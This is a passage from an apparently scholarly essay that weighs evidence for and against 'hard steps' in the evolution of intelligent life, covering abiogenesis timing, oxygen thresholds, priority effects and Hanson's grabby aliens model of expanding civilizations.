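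Uncertain dates weaken the result but don't reverse it. When Snyder-Beattie and colleagues let life take from 0 to 0.9 Gyr to appear and complex cells from 0.8 to 2.8 Gyr, the probability that the chance of completing both steps was better than 1 in 100 rose to 16%. In another version, the last steps could not begin until there was enough oxygen, and more than 60% of the probability still fell on chances below 1 in 10¹².

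The conclusion would be overturned by the *self-indication assumption*, which says that we should favour theories in proportion to the number of observers they imply. Our existence would then be strong evidence for short waits, because they produce more civilizations. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are reluctant to accept the assumption, since it would make us nearly certain that the universe is enormous or infinite before we looked at any astronomical evidence. That is a good reason to doubt the assumption, but philosophers have not settled the question.

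### Whether life starts quickly

Every list of candidate hard steps includes the origin of life, though it is also the step most often said to be easy. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, the astronomer David Kipping compares the hypothesis that life starts quickly, relative to the lifetime of the biosphere, with the hypothesis that it starts slowly. For the Earth's dates, the odds in favour of a quick start are at least the length of the habitable window divided by twice the time life took to appear, even after allowing for the selection effect.

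Kipping's window is 5.3 Gyr and opens with the first oceans, 4.4 Gyr ago. The result depends heavily on which evidence of early life he uses:

| Earliest evidence of life | Age | Odds for a quick start |
|---|---|---|
| Fossils in Greenland | 3.7 Gyr | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in an ancient crystal | 4.1 Gyr | 8.7 to 1 |
| Last universal common ancestor | 4.2 Gyr | 13 to 1 |

The last universal common ancestor is the organism from which all known life descends. Its date of 4.2 Gyr ago comes from comparing genes that had duplicated before it lived, using fossils and chemical traces to calibrate the rate of change. Odds of 10 to 1, which statisticians often call "strong" evidence, require life to have existed by about 4.14 Gyr ago. The ancestor's date could be anywhere from about 4.33 to 4.09 Gyr ago, and at the later end the odds are only about 8 to 1. Kipping warns that the date may not survive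 further scrutiny.

The result depends less on how long the biosphere will last. With the 4.2 Gyr date, the odds stay above 11 to 1 regardless of when the biosphere ends. If life began on Mars, they fall to about 9 to 1.

Kipping also points out that a quick start under Earth-like conditions doesn't mean life is common, because those conditions may be rare. The odds have to be combined with prior beliefs, so someone who thought a slow start was a hundred times more likely than a quick one should still favour a slow start by nearly eight to one.

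Whitmire reaches a similar conclusion in *The Abiogenesis Timescale* without using the date. He extends Carter's reasoning about unrelated timescales to the origin of life, which should then typically take either much less or much more time than a planet stays habitable. The chance of life arising on the young Earth was nearly 1 under the fast hypothesis and less than 1 in 10 under the slow one. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the fact that life did arise here raises the probability of the fast one to more than 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91.

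Whitmire compares this to a person wondering whether their parents used contraception. He supposes that the yearly chance of conception is 85% without it and 1% with it. If both cases start out equally likely, the person's existence makes it 99% probable that their parents didn't use it. This works because both kinds of couple exist, and one kind has far more children. But fast and slow origins of life are rival theories about all planets. Only one theory is true, and observers would find life on their own planet under either. The comparison therefore needs something like the self-indication assumption, which Whitmire acknowledges is controversial. Kipping's argument is stronger because it uses how early life began, which could have been different.

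Neither calculation estimates how likely a quick start was, which depends on chemistry. Endres (2025), in *The unreasonable likelihood of being*, tries to estimate how much information a first cell needed and arrives at about a billion bits. Most of that is the compressed computer code of a model that simulates a minimal bacterium, whose DNA holds only about a million bits. Collecting a billion bits in 500 million years would take about two bits a year. Endres estimates that the chemicals around a developing cell could have supplied about 100 bits a second, so the required rate could have been met even if almost all of them were lost.

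This works only if chemical progress toward a cell isn't lost. If progress can reverse at random, it has to continue in the same direction for about 250 million years at a time to produce a cell within 500 million years. If it typically reversed after a year, the first cell would take about 10¹⁷ years to form, some ten million times the age of the universe.

These figures are very rough. The code describes a modern bacterium, and the first thing that could copy itself was presumably much simpler. Endres's lower estimate, which counts only the network needed to make simple decisions, is between 100,000 and a million bits. Natural selection would also have begun to preserve gains as soon as something could copy itself, so the calculation doesn't show that life was improbable. It shows that the average wait could lie almost anywhere within a huge range, depending on unknown details of how early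 chemistry preserved its gains. This supports the wide range that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues allowed, at least for this step.

### Codes and their interpreters

In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why some steps should be hard. They think the two steps that matter most are the genetic code and symbolic language, which are close to the two Carter suggested in 1983.

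In the genetic code, each group of three letters in a gene stands for one amino acid. The cell's translation machinery reads the letters and assembles the protein. But genes written in the same code specify much of that machinery, so the code is useless without the machinery and the cell can't build the machinery without the code. Prokopenko and colleagues call this an *algorithmic bottleneck*. It requires symbols that stand for something, machinery that acts on them, and a loop in which the symbols help to specify the machinery.

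Prokopenko and colleagues see the same structure in language. Words mean something only to people who share the rules for interpreting them, and people learn and pass on those rules largely through language. Complex cells and animals don't meet all three conditions. They allow that these steps may still have been hard for other reasons, so their argument doesn't by itself reduce the number of hard steps to two.

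They explain the difficulty with game theory. Early molecules had to settle on the same code despite copying errors and freeloaders, and early humans had a similar problem with words. A population may move towards a shared code until a small disturbance pushes it away. It may also settle into a stable way of life without a code, such as one in which RNA does the work of proteins, and then lose the chance to develop a code. Prokopenko and colleagues conclude that the genetic code could be very rare and still appear early on the few planets that have it.

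A constant-rate hard step behaves differently. Suppose that crossing the bottleneck takes 50 Gyr on average, but life usually settles into a codeless state after 0.1 Gyr and never leaves it. The chance of ever crossing is then about 0.1/50, or 1 in 500, and almost all of it falls within the first few hundred million years. Doubling the time a planet stays habitable would not noticeably raise that chance. On the scale of billions of years, the bottleneck is therefore a try-once step and adds nothing to the exponent *n*. If settling into the codeless state took 20 Gyr on average, most planets would stop being habitable before life either settled or crossed, and the bottleneck would be an ordinary hard step that adds one to the exponent.

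All known life shares essentially the same genetic code, so the code is at least as old as the last common ancestor. If that ancestor lived 4.2 Gyr ago, the code appeared within about 0.2 Gyr of the first oceans. A constant-rate step would come that early about 20% of the time if it were one of six hard steps, and about 7% if it were one of two. In the try-once example, the step would come that early 86% of the time.

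The dates therefore favour the try-once version, but only modestly, because the 0.1 Gyr was chosen to suit them. An easy step with an average wait of 0.1 Gyr would fit just as well, since it produces the same dates as a try-once step that succeeds. Kipping's odds compare a fast constant rate with a slow one, so they are not evidence against a bottleneck that most planets fail early and permanently.

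The genetic code was a try-once step only if a whole planet can get stuck with codeless life. Codeless life in one hot spring would not stop a fresh attempt in another unless it spread everywhere and used up the ingredients. Prokopenko and colleagues give no rates for either process and say their analysis is not a detailed simulation of how the code evolved.

Language is easier to classify. It looks like a step that can be attempted repeatedly, because a single species may get stuck with a simpler way of communicating, but new species keep appearing. Prokopenko and colleagues note that birds and whales have communication with some of the structure of language, which suggests that several lineages have evolved part of what language requires. Its late arrival also fits this classification.

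If these two steps were the only difficult ones, and the genetic code was a try-once step, the exponent would be one. One hard step would leave half the window on average, and the Earth has about a fifth left. A remainder that small or smaller would occur about 20% of the time, so the dates don't exclude an exponent of one. This would matter for the grabby aliens model because Hanson and colleagues find that humanity looks very early unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than about 50 Gyr. With an exponent of one, the case for our earliness would depend on whether planets around small, long-lived stars can support advanced life.

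## The case that none of the steps was hard

If none of the steps was hard, the exponent *n* is zero, and something other than luck has to explain why intelligent life took 4.6 Gyr to appear on Earth. Mills and colleagues think conditions at the Earth's surface caused the delay. They argue that each kind of life had to wait for a change, such as a cooler sea or more oxygen in the air, and evolved fairly soon after it. In their view, humans came late because the Earth only recently became habitable for them.

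Carter rejected the idea that intelligence evolves quickly because he could think of no reason why it would then have taken so long on Earth. Mills and colleagues reply that geologists can suggest several reasons. They accept the selection effect and apply it to the environment, since nobody could have lived before the first rocky planets formed, and humans could not have lived before the air contained oxygen.

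Each of the five candidate steps seems to have happened only once, which is a difficulty for the proposal that none of them was hard. When a change in the environment removes a barrier, biologists expect several lineages to get past it at about the same time, because more than one will have been ready. A single success in 4 billion years looks more like luck. Supporters of the proposal therefore have to explain how a likely event could leave only one surviving lineage.

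### How a likely event can look unique

The simplest possibility is that the other lines died out and left no trace. The palaeontologist Geerat Vermeij examined this idea in 2006 by reviewing 23 innovations that biologists thought were unique, including the genetic code, sex, feathers and human language, and 55 that had evolved repeatedly, according to UC Davis' *Life, the Remake*. The unique ones were significantly more likely to be more than 540 million years old, as four of the five candidate steps are. He also looked at groups that had separately evolved the same feature fairly recently, such as a tooth on the shell that some sea snails use to attack prey. Between 50% and 75% of the groups with a fossil record contain five species or fewer, and groups that small can easily disappear.

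A living amoeba shows how a second origin could go unnoticed. Plants and algae carry out photosynthesis in small structures inside their cells that descend from bacteria an ancestor took in more than a billion years ago. The ancestors of the amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* got similar structures from a different bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists had long thought that such an event happened only once. They know of three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. Mills and colleagues point out that if the *Paulinella* group had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would recognize its fossils as a second origin.

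They suggest that the same could be true of complex cells, which arose when one microbe took in another. Some hard-to-classify fossils from the middle of Earth's history may come from separate mergers that left no descendants. *Paulinella* supports this only modestly, because its ancestor was already a complex cell that could swallow bacteria. The first merger had to happen without that advantage, or with only part of it.

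Lost lineages can explain the whole list only if nearly all the lineages that arose were lost. Suppose each of the four ancient steps happened ten times, and each origin had a 1 in 10 chance of leaving living descendants. The chance that the other nine origins all left no living descendants is 39% for one step and 2% for all four. If each origin had a 1 in 100 chance of leaving living descendants, the chance for all four steps is 70%.

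A trait that evolves early can also prevent similar traits from evolving later. Biologists call this a *priority effect*, and the best-studied example is the use of light for energy, which evolved twice. Some microbes use chlorophyll, held in large protein complexes that often have extra pigments attached to gather more light. Others use a single small protein that contains the pigment retinal and pumps protons across the cell membrane. In *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy*, Burnetti, Stroud and Ratcliff (2026) modelled both systems to find out why a third has never evolved.

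The chlorophyll system gets more energy from each unit of light, and the retinal system gets more from each unit of protein. Burnetti and colleagues calculated the best design of each for light levels from near darkness to well above full sunlight. Chlorophyll does better below about 186 micromoles of photons per square metre per second, roughly a tenth of full sunlight, and retinal does better above that. In the ocean, retinal becomes unusually common and chlorophyll unusually scarce at about the same level. A new system would start out crude and have to compete with a highly developed one at any light level.

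This is a good explanation of why light harvesting arose only twice. The second origin is also evidence that light harvesting was not a hard step. But the candidate step is photosynthesis that produces oxygen, which retinal microbes can't do and which arose in only one branch of the chlorophyll users. The Earth scientists Tim Lenton and Andrew Watson have speculated that the first oxygen producers outcompeted any rivals before the rivals could get the chemistry right, but there is no second case to check this against.

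Charles Darwin gave a similar explanation for why new life doesn't keep appearing, writing in a letter that suitable matter "at the present day … would be instantly devoured or absorbed". Priority effects are less convincing for complex cells. The biologists Austin Booth and Ford Doolittle accept that there may have been several separate mergers, but call the idea that our own branch outcompeted all the others "ecologically naive".

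Finally, an innovation may destroy the conditions in which it arose. Dirk Schulze-Makuch and William Bains call this "pulling up the ladder". Life began without oxygen in the air, and probably could not have begun with it. Photosynthesis then added oxygen to the air, which made a second origin of life much less likely.

Mills and colleagues suggest that humans may also have kept other species from evolving human-like intelligence, by driving out relatives such as the Neanderthals. They add that crows and octopuses use tools, that wolves follow another animal's gaze, and that no single ability separates humans from every other species. This seems to be their weakest case. Neanderthals shared nearly all of their evolutionary path with us, so they hardly count as an independent origin of intelligence. Human competition also can't explain why no other animal built a civilization in the hundreds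 of millions of years before humans existed. Mills and colleagues note that an industrial civilization in the distant past might have left no clear evidence, but that is no reason to believe there was one.

If early success blocks later attempts, we should expect to see a single origin whether the step was easy or hard, so a single origin isn't evidence either way. Priority effects remove one of the main arguments for hard steps, but they don't show that any particular step was easy. To show that, Mills and colleagues rely on the history of the environment.

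### When the Earth had enough oxygen

The air contained almost no oxygen until the Great Oxidation Event, between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago, when oxygen rose permanently above 0.001% of today's level. For more than a billion years afterwards, it was probably between 1% and 10% of today's level, though some estimates are as low as 0.05%. It settled near its present level between 420 and 400 million years ago. The table compares these dates with what Mills and colleagues estimate each step needed.

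| Step | Oxygen needed (share of today's level) | Available since | Share of the Earth's history already over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex cells | 0.001–0.4% | about 2.2 Gyr ago | 52% |
| Animals | perhaps 0.1–1% | disputed, but not before 2.2 Gyr ago | 52% or more |
| Humans | 53–59% | about 0.4 Gyr ago | 91% |
| Open fires, and so industry | 88% | about 0.4 Gyr ago | 91% |

The oxygen figure for humans comes from the highest places where people live permanently. Oxygen may have reached that level for short periods earlier, but not reliably. The dates show that Carter was wrong to picture the planet as equally suitable throughout its history, because for nine-tenths of it no amount of evolutionary luck could have produced a lasting human population.

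The first two candidate steps happened before there was oxygen in the air, so oxygen can't explain their timing. Mills and colleagues suggest that life had to wait for oceans to form and for the heaviest meteorite impacts to end, which happened between 4.5 and 3.9 Gyr ago.

Oxygen-producing photosynthesis may not have been possible until the sea cooled. The bacteria that evolved it cannot grow today above about 70 to 73°C, and some chemical evidence from ancient rocks suggests that the early ocean was hotter than that, but many climate models give 0 to 40°C. If the models are right, something else must have delayed the bacteria, perhaps a shortage of land and fresh water. It is easy to find some condition that changed at about the right time, so this part of the argument is much less secure than the part about oxygen thresholds for humans.

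How much oxygen the earliest animals needed is also uncertain. The estimate of 0.1–1% comes mostly from the physiology of living animals. If oxygen was already above that range 1.5 Gyr ago, as some researchers think, then a lack of it does not explain why animals took hundreds of millions of years longer to appear. If it was lower, animals may have evolved soon after it rose.

In experiments with yeast that grows in clusters, the clusters became much larger with no oxygen and at 72% of today's level, but stayed near their original size at 27%. Small amounts of oxygen might therefore have hindered the evolution of large bodies. But yeast may be a poor guide to early animals, because the single-celled ancestors of animals probably had whip-like tails that could stir the water and bring in more oxygen.

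### Complex cells and the oxygen rise

Complex cells are the best test because they need little oxygen, and the air has had enough for about 2.2 Gyr. Biologists disagree about how soon the cells followed. *The origin of eukaryotes and rise in complexity* argues that eukaryotes, the organisms with complex cells, appeared as oxygen rose. Molecular clock estimates of their origin, which are based on genetic differences, range from 2.10 to 0.91 Gyr ago. The latest estimate would put complex cells more than a billion years after the oxygen they needed.

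Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, tried to date the stages in the evolution of complex cells. When a gene duplicates, the two copies can take on different jobs, and the differences between them give an estimate of when they separated. They dated duplications in 135 gene families, all from before the last common ancestor of living complex cells. They estimate that the host cell was developing an internal skeleton, inner membranes and a nucleus between 3.0 and 2.25 Gyr ago. About 2.2 Gyr ago, it merged with the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, the part of the cell that uses oxygen to release energy. The last common ancestor lived between 1.80 and 1.67 Gyr ago.

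The merger happened at almost the same time as the Great Oxidation Event, which fits the idea that complex cells couldn't evolve until oxygen rose. The rest of the timeline doesn't fit as well. About 85% of the duplicated genes from the host's side had duplicated before the merger, in a largely oxygen-free ocean, and another 0.4 or 0.5 Gyr passed between the merger and the last common ancestor of today's complex cells. The whole process took more than a billion years, so it was not a quick response to rising oxygen. It was not necessarily a hard step either, because a long series of likely changes would also take a long time.

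Speijer (2026), in *Eukaryogenesis*, disputes the early dates. The new mitochondrion would have produced harmful forms of oxygen inside a host that had not evolved to cope with them. Host genes would have mutated faster, and selection for repair would have been strong. On a molecular clock, this burst of change could look like a much longer period of ordinary change. If Speijer is right, most of the host's development may have happened close to the merger, which would fit Mills and colleagues' argument better.

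### Whether easy steps fit the dates

Mills and colleagues offer an alternative to the hard-steps model that future work can test, but they do not claim to have refuted the model. Even if they are right about every oxygen threshold, a threshold shows only that a step was impossible before oxygen reached that level. The step could still have been very unlikely afterwards.

For about 0.4 Gyr, the atmosphere has had enough oxygen for humans to evolve, and complex life has roughly 1 Gyr left. If the step from the first land animals to humans was hard and could happen only within those 1.4 Gyr, it had about a 29% chance of happening in the first 0.4 Gyr. A single easy step with an average wait of 0.1 Gyr would have only a 2% chance of taking 0.4 Gyr or longer. A chain of several easy steps could take that long, so the dates are compatible with both the hard-step and easy-step models.

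The environment might also have changed by luck. Once bacteria were producing oxygen, it may have taken only about 100,000 years to overwhelm the gases that absorbed it, or it may not have built up until volcanoes or the Earth's crust changed hundreds of millions of years later. Mills and colleagues argue that oxygen would have built up eventually in either case, and some models of the Earth's chemistry produce the observed rises without a special trigger. But Mills and colleagues accept that on planets with a different mass, composition or orbit, oxygen might build up too late or never. If the rise was unlikely even on Earth, it was a hard step in geology instead of biology, and the exponent is not zero.

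On this account, the air took about 4.2 Gyr to become fit for humans, which is close to the total of about 5.6 Gyr for which Earth will be habitable. That similarity also still needs an explanation. Rising oxygen has no obvious connection with how quickly the Sun brightens, so the delay could easily have been much shorter or much longer. Mills and colleagues suggest that Earth may simply have been slow, and that oxygen may rise faster on other planets. The similarity would then be a coincidence, though perhaps not a very unlikely one. If the delay varies between planets and is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 100 Gyr, 7% of the planets that get enough oxygen within 5.6 Gyr would take at least 4.2 Gyr.

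A late date would be unsurprising if the usual delay were much longer than 5.6 Gyr, as with Carter's hard steps, but that would again imply that intelligence is rare.

### Replies from defenders of hard steps

Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, and added to it in February 2025 when the final version of the critique came out. He grants that any one of the great changes in the history of life might have been waiting for the right conditions, because "we just don't know enough to say otherwise". But the changes are roughly evenly spaced, and the typical gap is about as long as the time life on Earth has left. He can see no explanation for this overall pattern without hard steps except "a remarkable coincidence".

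Mills and colleagues agree that the spacing looks roughly even. Using the least disputed fossil evidence, they find that the gaps between the five candidates average 0.84 Gyr. But this is weak evidence because writers chose the candidates partly for their spacing. Mills and colleagues also object to using "major transitions" as a ready-made list. Biologists now define these as cases where separate organisms combine into a new kind of individual. That definition includes naked mole-rat colonies and has no special connection with the path to humans. The time left on Earth is better evidence for Hanson because nobody chose it, but it is only one number.

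Hanson also objects that the hypothesis makes the empty sky hard to explain. He estimates that visibly expanding civilizations arise about once per million galaxies. If no past step was hard, some try-once step must be extremely unlikely, and he complains that the critique suggests no candidate. The starting conditions of planets could be that step, but a million galaxies contain something like 10¹⁷ stars, so suitable planets would have to be extraordinarily rare. Mills and colleagues expect signs of technology to be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Hanson infers that the filter would then have to lie ahead of us, perhaps because visible expansion is impossible, but this doesn't show that the past steps were hard.

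Prokopenko and colleagues defend hard steps differently. They note that neither the five candidates nor Hanson's nine steps explicitly include the genetic code or symbolic language, which they consider the two real obstacles. Showing that the five were likely would leave these two unexplained. Rising oxygen cannot explain the genetic code, which arose more than a billion years before oxygen built up in the air.

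### What the air on other planets could show

Astronomers can begin to distinguish between the two models by measuring the gases around other rocky planets. This evidence would be free of the selection effect if astronomers chose the planets without knowing which ones had life. Mills and colleagues describe what they would expect to find on geologically active planets with liquid water and air made mainly of nitrogen, carbon dioxide and water vapour.

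| If this is true | Astronomers should find |
|---|---|
| The origin of life is a hard step | Gases produced by life are rare |
| Life starts easily, but oxygen-producing photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen is hard | Many planets have gases from microbes, but few or none have oxygen |
| There are no hard steps | Both kinds of planet are common, with oxygen mostly on the older ones, and signs of technology are common on planets that are old enough |

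A fairly small survey could be informative. If half of the old Earth-like planets had oxygen from photosynthesis, the chance of finding none on ten of them would be about 1 in 1,000. One clear detection would be strong evidence that this kind of photosynthesis was not a hard step, because a hard step should almost never have happened on a planet picked for being old and Earth-like. But it would be little evidence about complex cells, animals or intelligence. Bacteria alone can put oxygen in the air, so a planet covered in microbes might look much like the Earth did 1.5 Gyr ago. Only signs of technology would show that the later steps were likely too.

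A planet's age may also be a poor guide to how far its life has developed. The NAU Review's *Is a nearby advanced alien civilization out there* (2026) describes a proposal by Chris Doughty of Northern Arizona University and his co-authors that evolution depends on the total energy photosynthesis has captured. They estimate that life on Earth turned 2.4 × 10²⁵ grams of carbon into living matter in the 3.2 Gyr before vascular plants, which have internal channels for carrying water, and another 7 × 10²⁵ grams from then until humans arrived.

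Doughty's team applied the idea to 29 nearby planets that might have liquid water. One is TRAPPIST-1e, which orbits a dim red star 40 light-years away. The planet is several billion years older than the Earth, but it receives less light and probably always keeps the same side towards its star. The team estimates that any photosynthetic life there would have captured only 21% as much carbon as life on Earth, less than the Earth's total before vascular plants appeared. They conclude that any life there may still be microbial.

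The hypothesis rests on the history of a single planet and on the fact that warm, wet places on Earth today have more species. But if it is roughly right, an old planet around a red star could lack oxygen even if none of the steps is hard. Finding no oxygen there would then be weak evidence for hard steps, and astronomers would need to look at old planets that receive about as much light as Earth does.

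## Why humanity looks early, and the grabby aliens model

If intelligent life takes several hard steps, most of it should appear long after today. The chance of finishing *n* hard steps in time *T* grows as *T*ⁿ, which strongly favours planets that stay habitable for longer. A planet that stays habitable for 100 Gyr has about 18.5 times as long as the Earth's 5.4 Gyr, so with six hard steps it is 18.5⁶, or about 40 million, times as likely to produce a civilization. About 95% of stars outlive the Sun, and the smallest last some 20,000 Gyr. The universe is only 13.8 Gyr old and has turned about 8% of its gas into stars. Hanson and colleagues therefore ask why humans are already here.

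### How early humanity is

To measure the earliness, they add up the planets of every age on which a civilization could appear at date *t* after the Big Bang:

*α*(*t*) = *q* ∫ (*t* − *b*)ⁿ⁻¹ × *ρ*(*b*) × [*H*(*L*) − *H*(*t* − *b*)] d*b*

Here *b* is the date at which a star and its planets formed, so *t* − *b* is their age. The factor (*t* − *b*)ⁿ⁻¹ is the hard-steps rule written as a rate, so the exponent is one lower, as it was for cancer. *ρ*(*b*) is the rate at which suitable stars were forming at date *b*. The bracket is the share of planets still habitable at that age. In it, *H*(*x*) is the share that stay habitable for less than *x*, and *L* is the longest any planet can last. The constant *q* makes the total chance equal to one.

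Hanson and colleagues let *H* grow as the square root of the lifetime. The number of stars above a given mass falls roughly as the mass to the power 1.5, and a star's lifetime falls roughly as the cube of its mass, so the number of stars with lifetimes below a given value grows roughly as the square root of that value. They use a curve that rises, peaks and then decays for *ρ*. Overall star formation peaked about 4 Gyr after the Big Bang, but they put the peak for suitable stars at 12 Gyr, because nearby explosions made the early universe more dangerous for complex life.

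With six hard steps and no planet habitable for more than 10 Gyr, they find that at most 10.6% of advanced life appears before today. With three steps and a limit of 15 Gyr, the figure is under 10%. If planets can stay habitable for more than 1,000 Gyr, and small stars are as suitable as large ones, the figure is under 1% however many steps there are.

Being in the earliest tenth is only mildly surprising, so the size of the puzzle depends on how long planets can last and when suitable stars formed. The table shows the share of advanced life that appears before today, calculated from the formula with six hard steps and star formation that decays over 4 Gyr.

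| Longest time a planet stays habitable | Suitable stars peak at 12 Gyr | Suitable stars peak at 4 Gyr |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gyr | 9% | 47% |
| 20 Gyr | 0.5% | 5% |
| 100 Gyr | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

If planet lifetimes are limited to 10 Gyr and star formation had its ordinary peak, humanity comes almost exactly in the middle, but with a limit of 100 Gyr it is extremely early whichever peak is right. The paper's claim that humanity looks very early unless planets are short-lived and hard steps are also few is too strong, because a short limit on lifetimes removes most of the surprise even with six steps.

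### Whether small stars can host civilizations

The simplest solution to the puzzle is that planets around small stars don't produce civilizations. A small star is dim, so a planet has to orbit close to it to stay warm, and at that distance one side usually faces the star permanently. The star's flares may strip away the planet's air. The planet may also get too little ultraviolet light for the chemistry that leads to life, overheat while the star is young, or lose its plate tectonics.

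Hanson and colleagues reply that such handicaps would have to be nearly total for humanity not to look early. They weighted each star's suitability by the cube of its mass, so that a star half as heavy as the Sun counts for one-eighth as much. Humanity still looked early, because an eightfold or even thousandfold handicap is small next to an advantage of millions. They also object that the list of problems assumes life must follow a path like the Earth's. Many planets seem to be covered in ocean, where most of these problems matter much less.

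The argument about handicaps is good, though it is weaker for handicaps that slow life down throughout its history. Each hard step is less likely on a planet with less living matter, so the handicap applies at every step. A planet with a fifth of the Earth's living matter needs five times as long to have the same chance. For the planet that lasts 100 Gyr, this would cut the advantage from 40 million to about 2,600. The appeal to ocean worlds is less convincing. Intelligent animals might evolve in an ocean, but human technology began with fire, and nobody has shown how an industry could start under water. The case for a deadline depends heavily on whether the planets of small stars are barren, which nobody knows.

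### Expanding civilizations as a deadline

The earliness calculation assumes that one civilization's appearance has no effect on the chances of others. Hanson and colleagues drop this assumption. If some civilizations expand and fill the universe within the next several billion years, new civilizations won't have trillions of years to arise on the planets of small stars. Given that deadline, our appearance at 13.8 billion years is fairly ordinary. This explanation holds whatever path life takes, and it doesn't require the planets of small stars to be barren.

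The physicist Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, had already worked out much of the geometry. He borrowed it from the physics of phase transitions, in which bubbles of a new state start at random places and grow until they fill everything, like steam in boiling water. If expanders start independently of one another, the share of space that none has reached by a given time is e^(−*x*), where *x* is the average number that would have reached any one point by that time. When *x* is 1, 37% of space is still unreached.

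Humanity is only slightly early in Olson's model, so expanding civilizations aren't needed to explain its arrival time. He assumed that these civilizations appear in proportion to the number of Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 Gyr old, with no hard-steps rule and no long-lived small stars. In *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015), Olson calculates that on these assumptions, and without any expansion, the average civilization appears at 14.9 Gyr, with a standard deviation of 5.3 Gyr.

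Hanson and colleagues replaced Olson's birth rate with a simple power law. Their model makes four assumptions about grabby civilizations:

1. They all expand in every direction at the same constant speed until they meet another grabby civilization.
2. They clearly change how the space they hold looks.
3. In each region the size of a galaxy or smaller, the chance that one has appeared by time *t* grows as (*t*/*k*)ⁿ, where *k* sets how common they are. The chance of a new one falls to zero once another civilization takes the region.
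4. They last forever, unless another grabby civilization displaces them.

Only a few civilizations need to behave like this. Hanson and colleagues argue that on Earth, species and cultures that spread into new territory tend to leave more descendants there, whatever their individual members want.

### Estimating the three parameters

The model's three parameters are the power *n*, the constant *k* and the speed of expansion. When Hanson presented the model at the Foresight Institute, a participant recalled that the astronomer Frank Drake had ended a 1982 meeting about alien intelligence by saying, "you're arguing about the slope of the straight line through your data point." According to the Foresight Institute's *A Simple Model of Grabby Aliens*, Hanson replied that he was fitting three parameters to three kinds of data.

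The model takes its power from estimates of the number of hard steps in Earth's history, whose middle value is 6. Strictly, it needs the power for a whole galaxy, which Hanson and colleagues find is usually higher than the power for a single planet.

They estimate *k* from our own date. They assume that humanity has some chance of producing a grabby civilization within about 10 million years, and that this chance does not depend on time or place. Today's date is then roughly a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilizations begin, which fixes *k* to within about a factor of two if *n* is at least three.

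This doesn't require humanity to become grabby. They compare it to standing on a strange planet and judging from how things move that you could jump 1.3 metres, rather than the half a metre you would manage on Earth. You can learn about the planet's gravity from that estimate whether or not you jump.

### Why fast expansion is hard to see

The estimate of how fast grabby civilizations expand is based on the fact that humans don't see any. In the model, grabby civilizations hold between a third and a half of the universe at the average date when a new one begins. Their regions would usually look far larger than the full moon, so people could notice them with the naked eye.

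Fast expansion can explain this. Suppose a civilization starts to expand a billion light-years from here. Ignoring the growth of the universe, its light reaches us after 1 billion years. If its colonists travel at half the speed of light, they arrive after 2 billion years, so people here could watch them coming for a billion years. At 90% of the speed of light they arrive after 1.1 billion years, which leaves only about 100 million years to see them coming. At such speeds, most places are either already occupied or still too far away for the civilization's light to have arrived.

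Olson's formula gives the size of this effect. It covers all the places and times from which an expander's light could have reached us by now, weighted by how often expanders start there. If expanders travel at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, their colonists would also have reached us from a share *v*³ of these places and times. We know that no expander started there, because we are here. At half the speed of light, this rules out 12.5% of the places and times from which we could have seen an expander, and at 90% it rules out 73%.

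Hanson and colleagues compare the number of new civilizations that see no others with the number that see at least one. Expansion speeds below a third of the speed of light fit our empty sky very badly, especially if *n* is large, and they conclude that grabby civilizations expand at more than half the speed of light. If these civilizations change the space they occupy too subtly for astronomers to have noticed, we learn nothing about their speed, and the sky may contain long circular arcs where occupied regions end.

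This conclusion depends on how one reasons from one's own existence. In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, Olson and Ord (2021) start from the self-indication assumption. Slow expansion leaves more empty space for observers like us, so before considering any observations of the sky, they divide the prior probability of each speed by the speed cubed. Someone who thought 10% and 90% of the speed of light equally likely should then favour 10% by 729 to 1.

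Finding no expanders in the sky pushes the speed estimate back up. If the search would certainly have found any visible expander, the two effects cancel exactly. The chance that no expander has reached us is e^(−*Nv*³), where *N* is the average number that would have started close enough for us to see them. The chance that none of the others is visible is e^(−*N*(1−*v*³)). Multiplying the two gives e^(−*N*), the chance that none has started anywhere we could see, which does not depend on speed.

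For a given birth rate, the number of civilizations that see an empty sky is the same whether expansion is slow or fast. Slow expansion only adds civilizations that see aliens. If we should think of ourselves as a random draw from all new civilizations, including those that see aliens, the empty sky is evidence for fast expansion. Under the self-indication assumption, the empty sky doesn't change our original beliefs about speed.

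### Simulating the model

The simulation is short enough to describe in full:

1. Choose *n* and scatter about 100 million possible starting points in a box, each with a random position and a random time. The chance that a point's time falls before *t* grows as a power of *t*.
2. Go through the points from earliest to latest. Delete a point if an earlier surviving one, expanding at a fixed speed, would already have reached it.
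3. Treat the survivors as the grabby civilizations, and let each expand until it meets its neighbours.
4. Choose at random where humanity ranks among the survivors, set the time at that rank to 13.8 Gyr, and convert all other times to match.
5. Choose a speed, and stretch or shrink all the distances in proportion.

In a one-dimensional universe, suppose point A starts at position 0 at time 0.6, C at position 0.5 at time 0.8, and B at position 0.1 at time 0.9. Each spreads at a fixed speed of one unit of distance per unit of time. By time 0.9, A has spread 0.3 in each direction and passed B's position, so B never appears. A has spread only 0.2 when C starts 0.5 away, so C does appear. The two meet at time 0.95, when A has spread 0.35 and C has spread 0.15.

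Each point only needs to be checked against the survivors, because if a deleted point could have reached a later point, the civilization that prevented the deleted one could have reached the later point too.

Changing the speed or the constant *k* only rescales the pattern. For example, halving the speed halves the distances between civilizations. The simulations therefore need to vary only *n*, which is the main practical advantage of such a simple model.

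The simulation uses coordinates that grow with the universe, so galaxies stay roughly still in them. A thrown object would slow down in these coordinates, but an expanding civilization keeps a steady speed because it stops at each galaxy, gathers resources and sets out again.

### What the model predicts

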